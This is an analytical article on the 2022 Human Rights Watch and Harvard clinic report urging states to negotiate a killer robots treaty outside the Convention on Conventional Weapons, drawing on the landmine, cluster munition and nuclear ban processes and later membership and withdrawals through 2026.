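# "An Agenda for Action" (2022): the case for negotiating a killer robots treaty outside the Convention on Conventional Weapons

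## How the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons stalled, 2014 to July 2022

Autonomous weapons systems, which campaigners call killer robots, select and attack targets by processing sensor data, without a human choosing the target. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By the autumn of 2022 the talks had produced eleven general guiding principles but no treaty. On 10 November 2022 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page paper that urges governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, in a forum where no single state can stop them.

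Bonnie Docherty, who holds posts at both Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, was the lead author, and seven of the clinic's students worked on the research and writing. The report came out days before the CCW's annual meeting of 16–18 November. In *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* (2022), the clinic saw "no indication" that states at the meeting would agree to negotiate. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 190 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty, so the report is a campaigner's document. Its account of the meetings relies heavily on bulletins from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, another member of the coalition. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which is outside the campaign,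 covered the same meetings in its yearbook. Its chapters confirm the main events but suggest that states were less neatly divided than the report implies.

### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW is mostly a framework, with its restrictions on weapons set out in separate protocols that each cover one kind of weapon or hazard. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. In late 2022 the CCW had 126 states parties (the states bound by a treaty), and its five protocols had between 96 and 119 each. Any state party may propose a new protocol. In practice, the states parties first agree on a mandate (an instruction to a body on what to negotiate), and a conference of all of them then adopts the finished text. The protocol binds only the states that accept it. States parties usually order negotiations at the Review Conference, the CCW's main meeting, held about every five years.

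Between conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles the work on autonomous weapons. It replaced informal meetings in 2017. Despite its name, it consists of government delegations, and any state party can attend. The GGE discusses the issue and sends a report with recommendations to the states parties, but it cannot adopt a protocol.

Both bodies decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted by Human Rights Watch, defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A proposal can therefore pass without every state supporting it, but a single objection can block it, either when the GGE writes its recommendations or later when the conference sets the mandate. Docherty adds that the right to object is more useful to some states than to others, since a small state that blocks a text risks alienating allies it needs.

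### Three meetings, December 2021 to July 2022

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was supposed to produce a decision. The GGE's mandate was running out, and the group had met for 20 days that year, more than in any previous year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had drafted recommendations that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), the draft also tasked a new group to "negotiate an instrument". On the last day of the GGE's session, the substance was cut from the draft, and the chair reissued it as a personal summary, which committed nobody.

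Stop Killer Robots said the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia took it out. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin's SIPRI chapter on 2022, put most of the blame on Russia and, to a lesser extent, on India and Cuba. Cuba's inclusion is surprising because it had called for a binding treaty.

The Review Conference met the following week and adopted a mandate that delegations had mostly settled in private. The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could look at the example of the CCW's existing protocols, along with "other options related to the normative and operational framework" for such weapons. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate", and the reference to existing protocols is the closest it comes to mentioning a treaty. The group got ten days of meetings for 2022,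 half the previous year's number. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that an American delegate called the text "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and Switzerland, protested in a joint statement that states should invoke consensus to protect their positions "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted".

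The first session under the new mandate opened on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused to let the meeting adopt its agenda, arguing that sanctions discriminated against the Russian delegation because some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the five days. The new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then moved the session into an informal format, in which delegations could discuss the proposals but their discussions had no official standing. The webcast also stopped. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), the campaign asked to keep it running and the chair agreed, but Russia objected.

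In July the group met formally and spent four days working through a draft by Damico that set out possible prohibitions and regulations. On the Friday the chair held private consultations. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), a new draft without those sections then appeared at 5:15 p.m., the meeting moved to a room without interpreters, Russia resisted even grammatical corrections, and the group adopted the text at 10 p.m. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the options that delegations had raised, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, without recommending any of them. It recommends that the group "intensify" its consideration of proposals in 2023, and that verb is the main change from the old mandate.

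The delegations could not agree on how long to meet the next year. Germany proposed 20 days, with American and British support, but Russia and a few others insisted on fewer, so the delegations left the choice between 10 and 20 days to the November meeting. They also quarrelled over the record. Acheson (2022) reported in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* that Russia wanted the text to say nobody had objected to the informal format in March, after two days of objections from almost everyone else.

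At the same session, Russia and India interrupted an NGO as it commented on the draft report. Russia argued that under the rules of procedure NGOs are observers and may not propose changes to a text under negotiation. Damico, the chair, let the speaker continue. The next evening Russia tried to have NGOs removed from the room, and Damico again refused, with support from the United States, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and other states.

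### Who wanted what

The GGE had ten written proposals before it in 2022. Boulanin sorts them by whether they start from the view that international humanitarian law, the existing law on conduct in war, is enough to govern these weapons.

Eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, thought it was not and tabled a draft Protocol VI. The draft would prohibit systems that violate humanitarian law or that militaries would use outside "meaningful human control", the campaign's term for the degree of human judgment over force that the law should require. It would regulate the rest. Chile and Mexico proposed elements of their own binding text, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, also asked for a binding text. A paper from eight European states, including France and Germany, also combined prohibitions with regulations but left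 the legal form open. Boulanin reads China's paper in much the same way.

On the other side, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed a set of non-binding principles and good practices. The United Kingdom separately suggested a manual on how humanitarian law applies. Human Rights Watch says Russia opposed any new rules, which is slightly too strong if "rules" includes guidance. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's SIPRI chapter on 2021, notes that Russia said it could accept a non-binding manual or compendium.

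Besides wanting the weapons, the objectors had legal and humanitarian arguments. India, Russia and the United States held that existing law already covers the problem, because an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants is unlawful whether a person or a machine carries it out. The United States also argued that states should agree on which limits they need before deciding whether to make them binding. Several governments thought the weapons might spare civilians. In the 2021 talks, France, Japan, Russia and the United States maintained that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines could improve compliance with it. In a July 2022 paper, Russia added that machines do not act from revenge or panic. Cuba replied that a soldier's capacity for panic might be useful.

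Acheson (2022), in *Weapons don't save lives*, calls the claimed benefits of autonomous weapons fiction and points to drone strikes on weddings, funerals and markets. Humans operated those drones, so the strikes show that precise weapons under human control still kill civilians, but not whether autonomous weapons would kill more or fewer. Neither side had much evidence from the field in 2022.

### The four faults

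Docherty traces the failure to four faults in the forum. The first is the lack of a common purpose. Most states parties wanted binding rules, a few military powers wanted voluntary ones, and no drafting could satisfy both. This seems right, though "most" needs some qualification. Part of the evidence is the Non-Aligned Movement's statement, but India belongs to that movement and opposes a treaty, so the statement doesn't show that every member supported one. Some of the Europeans who backed prohibitions and regulations had not asked for a treaty. States that wanted new rules also did not necessarily want a new venue. In *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), Article 36 complained that Norway, the Netherlands and Germany still called the CCW the only appropriate forum.

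Human Rights Watch treats consensus as the main fault. At the three meetings, most delegations got a weaker mandate than they wanted, one state held up the agenda, and a report lost its substance on the last day. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) reports that the United States delegation defended the practice in December 2021, describing the essence of multilateralism as being to "recognise divergences but stay committed to keep working until we can achieve consensus". That is a fair account of how consensus ought to work, but it gives the majority no way to tell whether a state is still looking for agreement or is willing to wait indefinitely.

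The third fault is the lack of deadlines. The GGE had to report every year, but it never had to produce a result by a set date. A deadline alone probably would not have helped. The Sixth Review Conference was effectively a deadline, and everyone prepared for it, but it passed without a treaty. A government that prefers no treaty loses nothing when time runs out, so a deadline puts pressure on objectors only if the other governments can go ahead without them.

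Docherty lists threats to inclusivity last, meaning that small and medium-sized states cannot turn their numbers into results and that Russia and India tried to silence NGOs. The first point repeats the complaint about consensus. The chair turned back both attempts to silence NGOs in July, with help from the American and British delegations, which also opposed a treaty. The loss of the webcast in March did shut observers out. Boulanin found that the procedural fights significantly cut the time available for discussing the proposals.

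### Blinding lasers, a ban agreed by consensus

Consensus alone does not explain the failure, because the CCW has banned at least one weapon that a major power might want under the same practice. In October 1995, its states parties adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly begun to field such lasers, and campaigners want autonomous weapons banned at a similarly early stage.

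Two circumstances made the ban on blinding lasers possible. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy only weeks before the protocol was adopted. Armies also had to give up little. They can still use laser rangefinders and target designators, and the ban does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of a legitimate military use of lasers.

Autonomy is a much larger thing to give up, because designers can build it into drones, ships and air defences, and several of the objectors were investing in it heavily. Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the December 2021 talks, told Kahn that states which banned landmines and cluster munitions had known exactly what they were giving up, whereas nobody yet knew what autonomous weapons could do. The laser protocol suggests that such uncertainty need not prevent a ban if the ban is narrow. The physicist Max Tegmark and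 the computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed a narrower ban, on small autonomous weapons designed mainly to target people, hoping that the great powers would see it as in their interest. Noel Sharkey, a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, dismissed that as a fringe view.

The consensus rule determined the outcome of the disagreement over autonomous weapons, though it did not cause the disagreement. In December 2021, the states that wanted negotiations got only ten more days of discussion. Under a voting rule, they could have tried to open negotiations over American and Russian objections, although a vote would not have made the objectors sign any resulting treaty. The consensus rule also let a dispute about flights and sanctions, unrelated to anyone's view of the weapons, take up two days of the March session.

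### The calls to go elsewhere

Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic, had raised the idea of leaving the CCW before they published Docherty's report. Their 23-page briefing, *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), came out on 1 December, before the Review Conference. Much of it explained why existing law falls short. It also asked states to agree on a CCW mandate to negotiate a protocol and, "if that fails", to start negotiations elsewhere as soon as possible, either in a stand-alone process run by willing states or in the UN General Assembly. In the press release, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Docherty already favoured an independent process, which she called "more effective and inclusive" than the alternatives. She said it would need the active support of political leaders.

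After the mandate failed, the fallback became the campaign's plan. Researchers outside the campaign were moving the same way. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a paper for the German policy institute SWP, Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) reported that some delegates privately admitted the talks might have failed, and thought it was time to consider other formats. In June 2022 Stop Killer Robots published a briefing paper, *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems: The Way Forward*. It called for a process "open to all states but blockable by none" and set out the same two routes, with practical first steps such as regional conferences and a joint statement at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The campaign counted 70 CCW states parties that had asked for binding rules, about 56 per cent of the 126, which is a majority but well short of two thirds.

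*An Agenda for Action* stopped seeking a CCW mandate, which "Crunch Time" had still put first. It added to the earlier papers the record of the failed meetings and the histories of three treaties that states had negotiated in other forums. Docherty drew four features of a successful process from those histories and used them to answer governments that wanted a treaty but hesitated to pursue one outside the CCW.

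## Three treaties negotiated in other forums, 1996 to 2017

The CCW conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 also considered antipersonnel landmines, but it achieved much less on them. Delegates met in Vienna that autumn and in Geneva the next year ("An Agenda for Action" dates both meetings a year too early), while UN agencies and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were calling for a total ban. In May 1996 the delegates adopted an amended protocol that left the mines legal. It required armies to make their mines detectable, and to fence and mark minefields unless the mines would self-destruct. Governments could delay some of these requirements for nine years. Human Rights Watch cites an earlier analysis that blamed the weak result largely on the consensus rule.

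### The Ottawa Process and the Mine Ban Treaty

In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa to plan a worldwide ban. Canada opened full participation only to governments that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the states to negotiate a treaty and return to sign it at the end of 1997.

Canada then led the work with a core group that included Austria, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa. Preparatory conferences followed in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels in the first half of 1997. To take full part in the final negotiations, a state had to sign the Brussels Declaration, a commitment to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year. Observers could include other states, UN agencies, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs. The negotiators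 met in Oslo on 1 September and adopted the treaty on 18 September. More than 120 states signed it in Ottawa that December.

The United States took part in Oslo and asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force, but the other delegations refused. Under CCW practice the Americans could have held up the text until they won concessions, but in Oslo a substantive change to the draft needed two thirds of the votes. As a result, the United States never joined the treaty, arguing that it still needed the mines on the Korean peninsula, even though President Clinton had been an early champion of a ban (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

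Human Rights Watch, which helped found the landmine campaign, gives campaigners much of the credit for defeating the American proposals and for adding provisions to help victims. It quotes an American negotiator who agreed that they were influential but complained that NGO delegations sat around the table and that "it was a free for all". The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

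The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land.

### The Oslo Process and the Convention on Cluster Munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, many of which don't explode until somebody disturbs them. A 2003 CCW protocol dealt with clearing unexploded weapons of all kinds after a war, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. In the summer of 2006, Israel used them widely in Lebanon. A few months later, at the CCW's Third Review Conference, a group of states proposed negotiating a protocol on cluster munitions, but objections from several others blocked the proposal. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the CCW.

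Norway and six partners (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) copied much of the Canadian method. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a ban on cluster munitions. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Only states that endorsed the Wellington Declaration, and so agreed to negotiate from an existing draft, could participate fully in the final negotiations in Dublin. There, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation on 30 May 2008.

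The core group also kept control of the text by rewriting its draft after each conference and deciding which suggestions to include. UN negotiators, by contrast, often leave every disputed option in the draft, in brackets, for delegations to argue over.

The states in Dublin included producers and owners of cluster munitions, and contaminated countries such as Laos and Lebanon. China, Russia and the United States stayed out. Norway paid for poorer delegations to attend, and the UN Development Programme helped run the sponsorship programme. NGOs, grouped in the Cluster Munition Coalition, could speak throughout the negotiations but could not formally propose wording or take part in the adoption. Dozens of survivors campaigned alongside them, and the ICRC circulated legal analyses of the draft.

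### What the two-thirds rule changes

Under the Dublin rules, the president could put the whole treaty to a vote if states failed to agree, and a text needed two thirds of the votes cast to pass. If all 107 states had voted, a text would have needed 72 votes, so blocking it would have taken 36 opponents, rather than the one needed under consensus.

The same threshold applied to amendments. A state that wanted to weaken the draft needed 72 votes, and 36 states could defend the existing wording, so who had written the draft mattered. An objector without many allies in Dublin could only accept the core group's text or stay out, whereas an objector in the CCW can cause a deadlock that results in no treaty, which it may want.

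Neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty went to a vote, so there is only indirect evidence that the voting rule produced them. Delegates knew that a vote was possible, which probably discouraged holdouts. But every full participant had also signed a declaration in favour of a treaty, and a group selected that way might have agreed on a text by consensus. The possibility of a vote also did not stop countries from bargaining. Several American allies wanted members to be able to join military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions, and the convention allows this.

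### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of frustration with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members try to adopt the results of their review conferences by consensus. The NPT obliges its members to pursue disarmament, and many states without nuclear weapons thought that the nuclear powers were ignoring this duty while modernising their arsenals. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. Austria closed the last of them with a pledge to work for a prohibition, which 127 states eventually endorsed. (The report has all 127 signing at the conference.)

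The 2015 NPT conference ended without an agreed declaration. That December, 138 members of the UN General Assembly voted to set up a working group on new legal measures, which in 2016 recommended negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch gives 123 votes for the resolution that opened the negotiations, but that was the October count in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly adopted it on 23 December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. That is still about three quarters of the votes cast, so the lower figure doesn't weaken the argument.

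A UN conference is open to all member states, so the organisers could not make a pledge a condition of attending. But the nuclear-armed states chose not to attend, and the delegations that did mostly agreed on what they wanted. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa formed the core group. The conference met for one week in March 2017 and three more in June and July. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

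Of the three treaties, only the nuclear weapons ban needed a vote. With 123 votes cast, adopting the text required 82 in favor, and stopping it would have required 42 against. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection alone would have blocked the treaty, but Singapore's abstention would not have, because abstaining doesn't count as objecting. The nuclear powers would also have had a good reason to attend, since any one of them could have blocked the treaty.

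The UN negotiations were less open to outsiders than those in Oslo or Dublin. NGOs, including the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, could attend plenary sessions and hold side events, and victims of nuclear use and testing spoke. But delegates worked on the final wording in closed sessions, without the NGOs or the ICRC.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
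|---|---|---|---|
| Failed consensus forum | CCW Review Conference, 1995–96 | CCW Review Conference, 2006 | NPT Review Conference, 2015 |
| Launch | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, November 2006 | General Assembly, December 2016 |
| Full participants | Signatories of the Brussels Declaration | States endorsing the Wellington Declaration | Any UN member |
| Adoption | September 1997, no vote | May 2008, no vote | July 2017, 122 to 1 |
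| NGOs in final talks | Observers in the room | In the room, without formal proposals | Shut out of closed sessions |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 |
| Major powers outside | China, Russia, United States | China, Russia, United States | All nuclear-armed states |

### Membership and effects by late 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the landmine campaign's yearly survey. Five have since left and Lebanon has joined. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026), from the treaty's own office, lists 35 states outside the treaty and over 53 million mines destroyed by members, slightly fewer than the 55 million in the 2022 report. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity MAG, gives 163 square kilometres cleared in 2025. China, Russia and the United States have never joined the treaty, though all three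 accepted the weaker CCW landmine protocol.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the Monitor's latest count of 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, account for about half of the casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the high total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That explanation fits Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines. In Syria, however, a Monitor co-author attributes the casualties to civilians returning to land contaminated by earlier fighting.

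Human Rights Watch also maintains that the treaty has stigmatised the mines, even among states outside it. American conduct may be the best evidence. Abramson notes that for years the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But the Biden administration announced in late 2024 that it would send mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use.

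For cluster munitions, the clearest result is the destruction of members' stocks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) records that all 41 members with stockpiles to destroy have destroyed them, a total of nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The campaign's survey, summarised in Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), counts 42 such members and gives similar totals. It found no confirmed use by any member since joining, although the weapons were reportedly used in Mali, which is a member, and investigators have not yet established who used them.

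The record is much worse outside the convention. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions in the survey's latest reporting period, and 18 non-members still make them or reserve the right to. The survey counted at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. That is the second-highest total since the survey began, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026), and MAG (2026) reports that casualties rose by nearly 240 per cent from 2024.

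States that valued the weapons least were presumably the most willing to give them up, so comparing members with non-members overstates the convention's effect. Still, governments that destroy more than a million munitions are giving up something. The convention also has some support among non-members. China, which still produces cluster munitions, regularly votes for the General Assembly's annual resolution backing it. Votes for the resolution fell from at least 144 a year in 2021–2023 to 121 in 2024, then rose to 138 in 2025.

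The nuclear ban has grown from 68 members in October 2022 to 75, with another 26 signatories, according to a UN News story on allAfrica (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Its members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) describes an agreement to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, with its long-term funding unresolved. The members also adopted a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

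They adopted all of this by consensus. The latest NPT review conference, by contrast, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Consensus evidently works well enough among states that want the same thing, which suggests that the choice of participants mattered at least as much to these treaties as the voting rule did.

### The withdrawals

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition convention. ICRC officials called the step unprecedented because no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Lithuania's defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, had told parliament the previous July that a country preparing its defence should not announce which capabilities it would refuse to use. In the same speech, reported by LRT (2024), he complained that Lithuania could not buy cluster munitions, train with them or allow their transfer to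 allies outside the convention. In its formal notice, circulated by the United Nations (2024), Lithuania cited the need for a "full spectrum of defensive tools". The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence said more bluntly that Russia had become a direct threat since Lithuania joined. Kasčiūnas thought that joining had been a mistake in the first place, and the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* quotes him as dating that realisation to 2016.

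The landmine withdrawals followed the same reasoning. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) justifies the recommendation on the grounds that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland joined them in April. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Finland and Poland left in early 2026, so the withdrawals came too late to explain the casualties of 2025.

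Some of the five wanted the mines more than others. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing them, while Estonia's minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in a separate statement reported by Euronews (2025) that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them. He presented the decision as regional solidarity. Lithuania's minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, said it sent a "clear message" about protecting the region's borders.

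Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. Its neighbours had therefore given up weapons that their most likely enemy kept, and after 2022 they no longer thought this was safe. The remaining members of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Geneva in December 2025 and expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that the wording was too weak.

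Ukraine is a member of the treaty, which does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. The other members rejected the suspension and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them. ABC News reported that the landmine campaign's 2026 survey found Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines.

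## What the report proposed in November 2022, and the objections

In "An Agenda for Action", Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic call on states to negotiate a binding treaty outside the CCW "as soon as possible". Governments could do this in an independent process or through the UN General Assembly, and Docherty does not choose between them. She asks that either one have four features:

- a common purpose of creating new law, so that every party negotiates in good faith towards the same goal;
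- decisions by majority vote, and not by consensus, on both procedure and substance;
- a clear and ambitious deadline for finishing the treaty, with enough time to consider humanitarian and security concerns;
- wide participation by states, UN agencies, international institutions and NGOs.

### How the features are meant to work

The common purpose matters most, because it determines who negotiates. Delegates who have already agreed that there will be a treaty can spend their time on definitions and obligations. Docherty quotes an Austrian ambassador who said the negotiators' "high unity of purpose" was a key reason the nuclear ban talks moved quickly. Governments that do not share the purpose can stay away and join later. The pledge lets Austria, for example, negotiate without Russia, even though the two still disagree.

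"An Agenda for Action" recommends a "majority vote" on everything, whereas the earlier landmine, cluster munition and nuclear ban talks all required two thirds for matters of substance and a simple majority only for procedure. Docherty describes the two-thirds rule with approval, so she presumably means the same rule here.

She argues that the mere possibility of a vote makes states compromise. A delegation that expects to lose does better to offer its support early in return for changes. The majority has a reason to accept some of these offers, because a treaty with more members carries more weight. Her argument is convincing for governments that eventually want to join the treaty. A government that is content to stay outside loses much less when others outvote it, so allowing votes would probably put more pressure on Canada or Japan than on Russia.

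Deadlines are meant to keep the talks moving. The three model treaties took between seven and fifteen months from launch to adoption. The seven-month figure is for the nuclear ban and understates the time it took, because it starts with the UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2016 and leaves out the conferences that had built support since 2013. Docherty proposes no date for autonomous weapons, but in August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that one year of negotiations would be enough.

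One argument for wide participation is expertise. Mine clearers and survivors knew things about landmines that diplomats did not, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would need people who understand the software. Docherty also expects NGOs that helped shape a treaty to press governments to join and comply with it.

### An independent process or the General Assembly

*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2021), the briefing that preceded the report, compared the two routes more directly. An independent process can begin as soon as one government sends out invitations. Its hosts can require a pledge from those who attend and let NGOs take part almost as equals. But somebody has to host the meetings and pay for them. Soon after the Review Conference of December 2021, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued in the World Politics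 Review column *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared* that such a host was missing. She wanted a lead state with "deep enough pockets" and suggested New Zealand, Austria or Germany, although Germany was still calling the CCW the only appropriate forum in 2022.

A General Assembly process starts with a vote and invites every UN member. SIPRI reports this wider membership as one of the main arguments for moving the talks, since the Assembly has 193 members and the CCW had only 127 parties when SIPRI counted. The result also carries UN authority, which Human Rights Watch believes makes it harder for opponents to dismiss.

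However, the Assembly is slower, and in 2017 it kept NGOs out of the sessions that settled the text of the nuclear ban. Docherty criticizes any process "that follows that model" for "a serious omission", but the Assembly could adopt more open rules next time.

A General Assembly process also could not keep out opponents of a treaty. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban, so those negotiations give little idea of how talks would go with determined opponents taking part. The United States, Russia and India have been active in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons and might well attend. Under a two-thirds rule they would need 65 of the 193 members to block a text, but they could propose amendments, use up time and lobby smaller states.

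Docherty had preferred an independent process in 2021. A year later, "An Agenda for Action" left the choice of route open, which made sense for campaigners who needed any willing government to act. It also left governments to decide whether they wanted the objectors to take part in the negotiations, which is the main difference between the routes.

### Four worries among supporters of a treaty

Docherty devotes the last part of the report to governments that want a treaty but hesitate to leave the CCW. Some had told her organisation privately that they feared leaving would look like bad faith, because they had asked for progress in the CCW for years and other delegations had finally submitted three proposals in March 2022.

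Docherty replies that the goal matters more than the forum. Two of the three proposals were for non-binding documents, which she thinks would legitimise the weapons. The third was for a protocol, which had no realistic chance. Work in the CCW could continue alongside a new process. She points to the guiding principles that CCW members adopted in 2019, which call the convention "an appropriate framework" and so leave room for other frameworks.

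She is right about the wording, but Russia has cited the same principles to support the opposite conclusion. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), a verbatim record of the General Assembly's disarmament committee, quotes the Russian delegate as saying the principles reaffirm that the GGE is "the only and best forum".

The worry about appearances is harder to dismiss. Carpenter, who supports the move, writes that campaigners "have always hoped" to take the issue to a friendlier forum, and that they used the CCW to recruit allies rather than to win over the states with a veto. That strategy is sensible, but it is also what a suspicious delegate would accuse them of. Governments had a better defence than the campaign, because supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had stayed in the CCW for more than eight years. The landmine and cluster munition processes, as Carpenter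 points out, left after one failed conference each.

Other governments doubted that a treaty negotiated outside the UN would have enough legitimacy. Docherty calls such concerns "unfounded". UN agencies took part in the landmine and cluster munition talks. The UN secretary-general is the depositary for both resulting treaties, receives their members' reports and convenes their meetings. Docherty adds that states have accepted these treaties at least as widely as the CCW.

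The membership figures only partly support this. In October 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, well ahead of the CCW's 126 and the 96 to 119 for its protocols. The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110, which was 16 fewer than the CCW but in the middle of the range for the protocols. The protocols are the fairer comparison because they contain the actual restrictions. The cluster munition convention was also only 14 years old, while the CCW dates from 1980. Membership has changed little since 2022. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the CCW at 128 parties, and the membership of each of the other two treaties has changed by only two.

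So governments join treaties of this kind about as readily as they join CCW protocols. But governments that stay out may not respect the result. *Crunch Time* had already conceded that the results of an Assembly process are harder to dismiss than those of an independent one, which would be a disadvantage of negotiating outside the UN.

The most serious worry was that the countries building the weapons would not take part. Docherty answers that any state could join the talks if it accepted their purpose. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two thirds of those that had produced or used them. She argues that if the military powers stay away, the other states can write stronger rules, and those rules will influence the absent states by stigmatising the weapons.

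The comparison with Oslo does not look promising. In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch (2022) named ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons: Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of them had proposed voluntary principles in the CCW, and three others, India, Israel and Russia, had opposed a binding protocol. So at least seven of the ten would have had to change policy before they could sign a pledge to negotiate a treaty.

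The remaining argument is about stigma. Margarita Petrova, who studied how the landmine and cluster munition bans spread, argues that opposition from great powers need not hold back a new norm, and finds that it can cause the norm to take off when NGOs and leading states actively promote it. Carpenter likewise thinks these treaties have changed the behaviour of countries that never signed them. She suggests that the nuclear ban may have encouraged the five permanent members of the Security Council to declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but this example is weak because Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same formula in 1985.

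Stigma also depends on outsiders being able to see what a country has done. A landmine leaves evidence in the ground, but after a drone strike an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target. A government can then claim that a person did.

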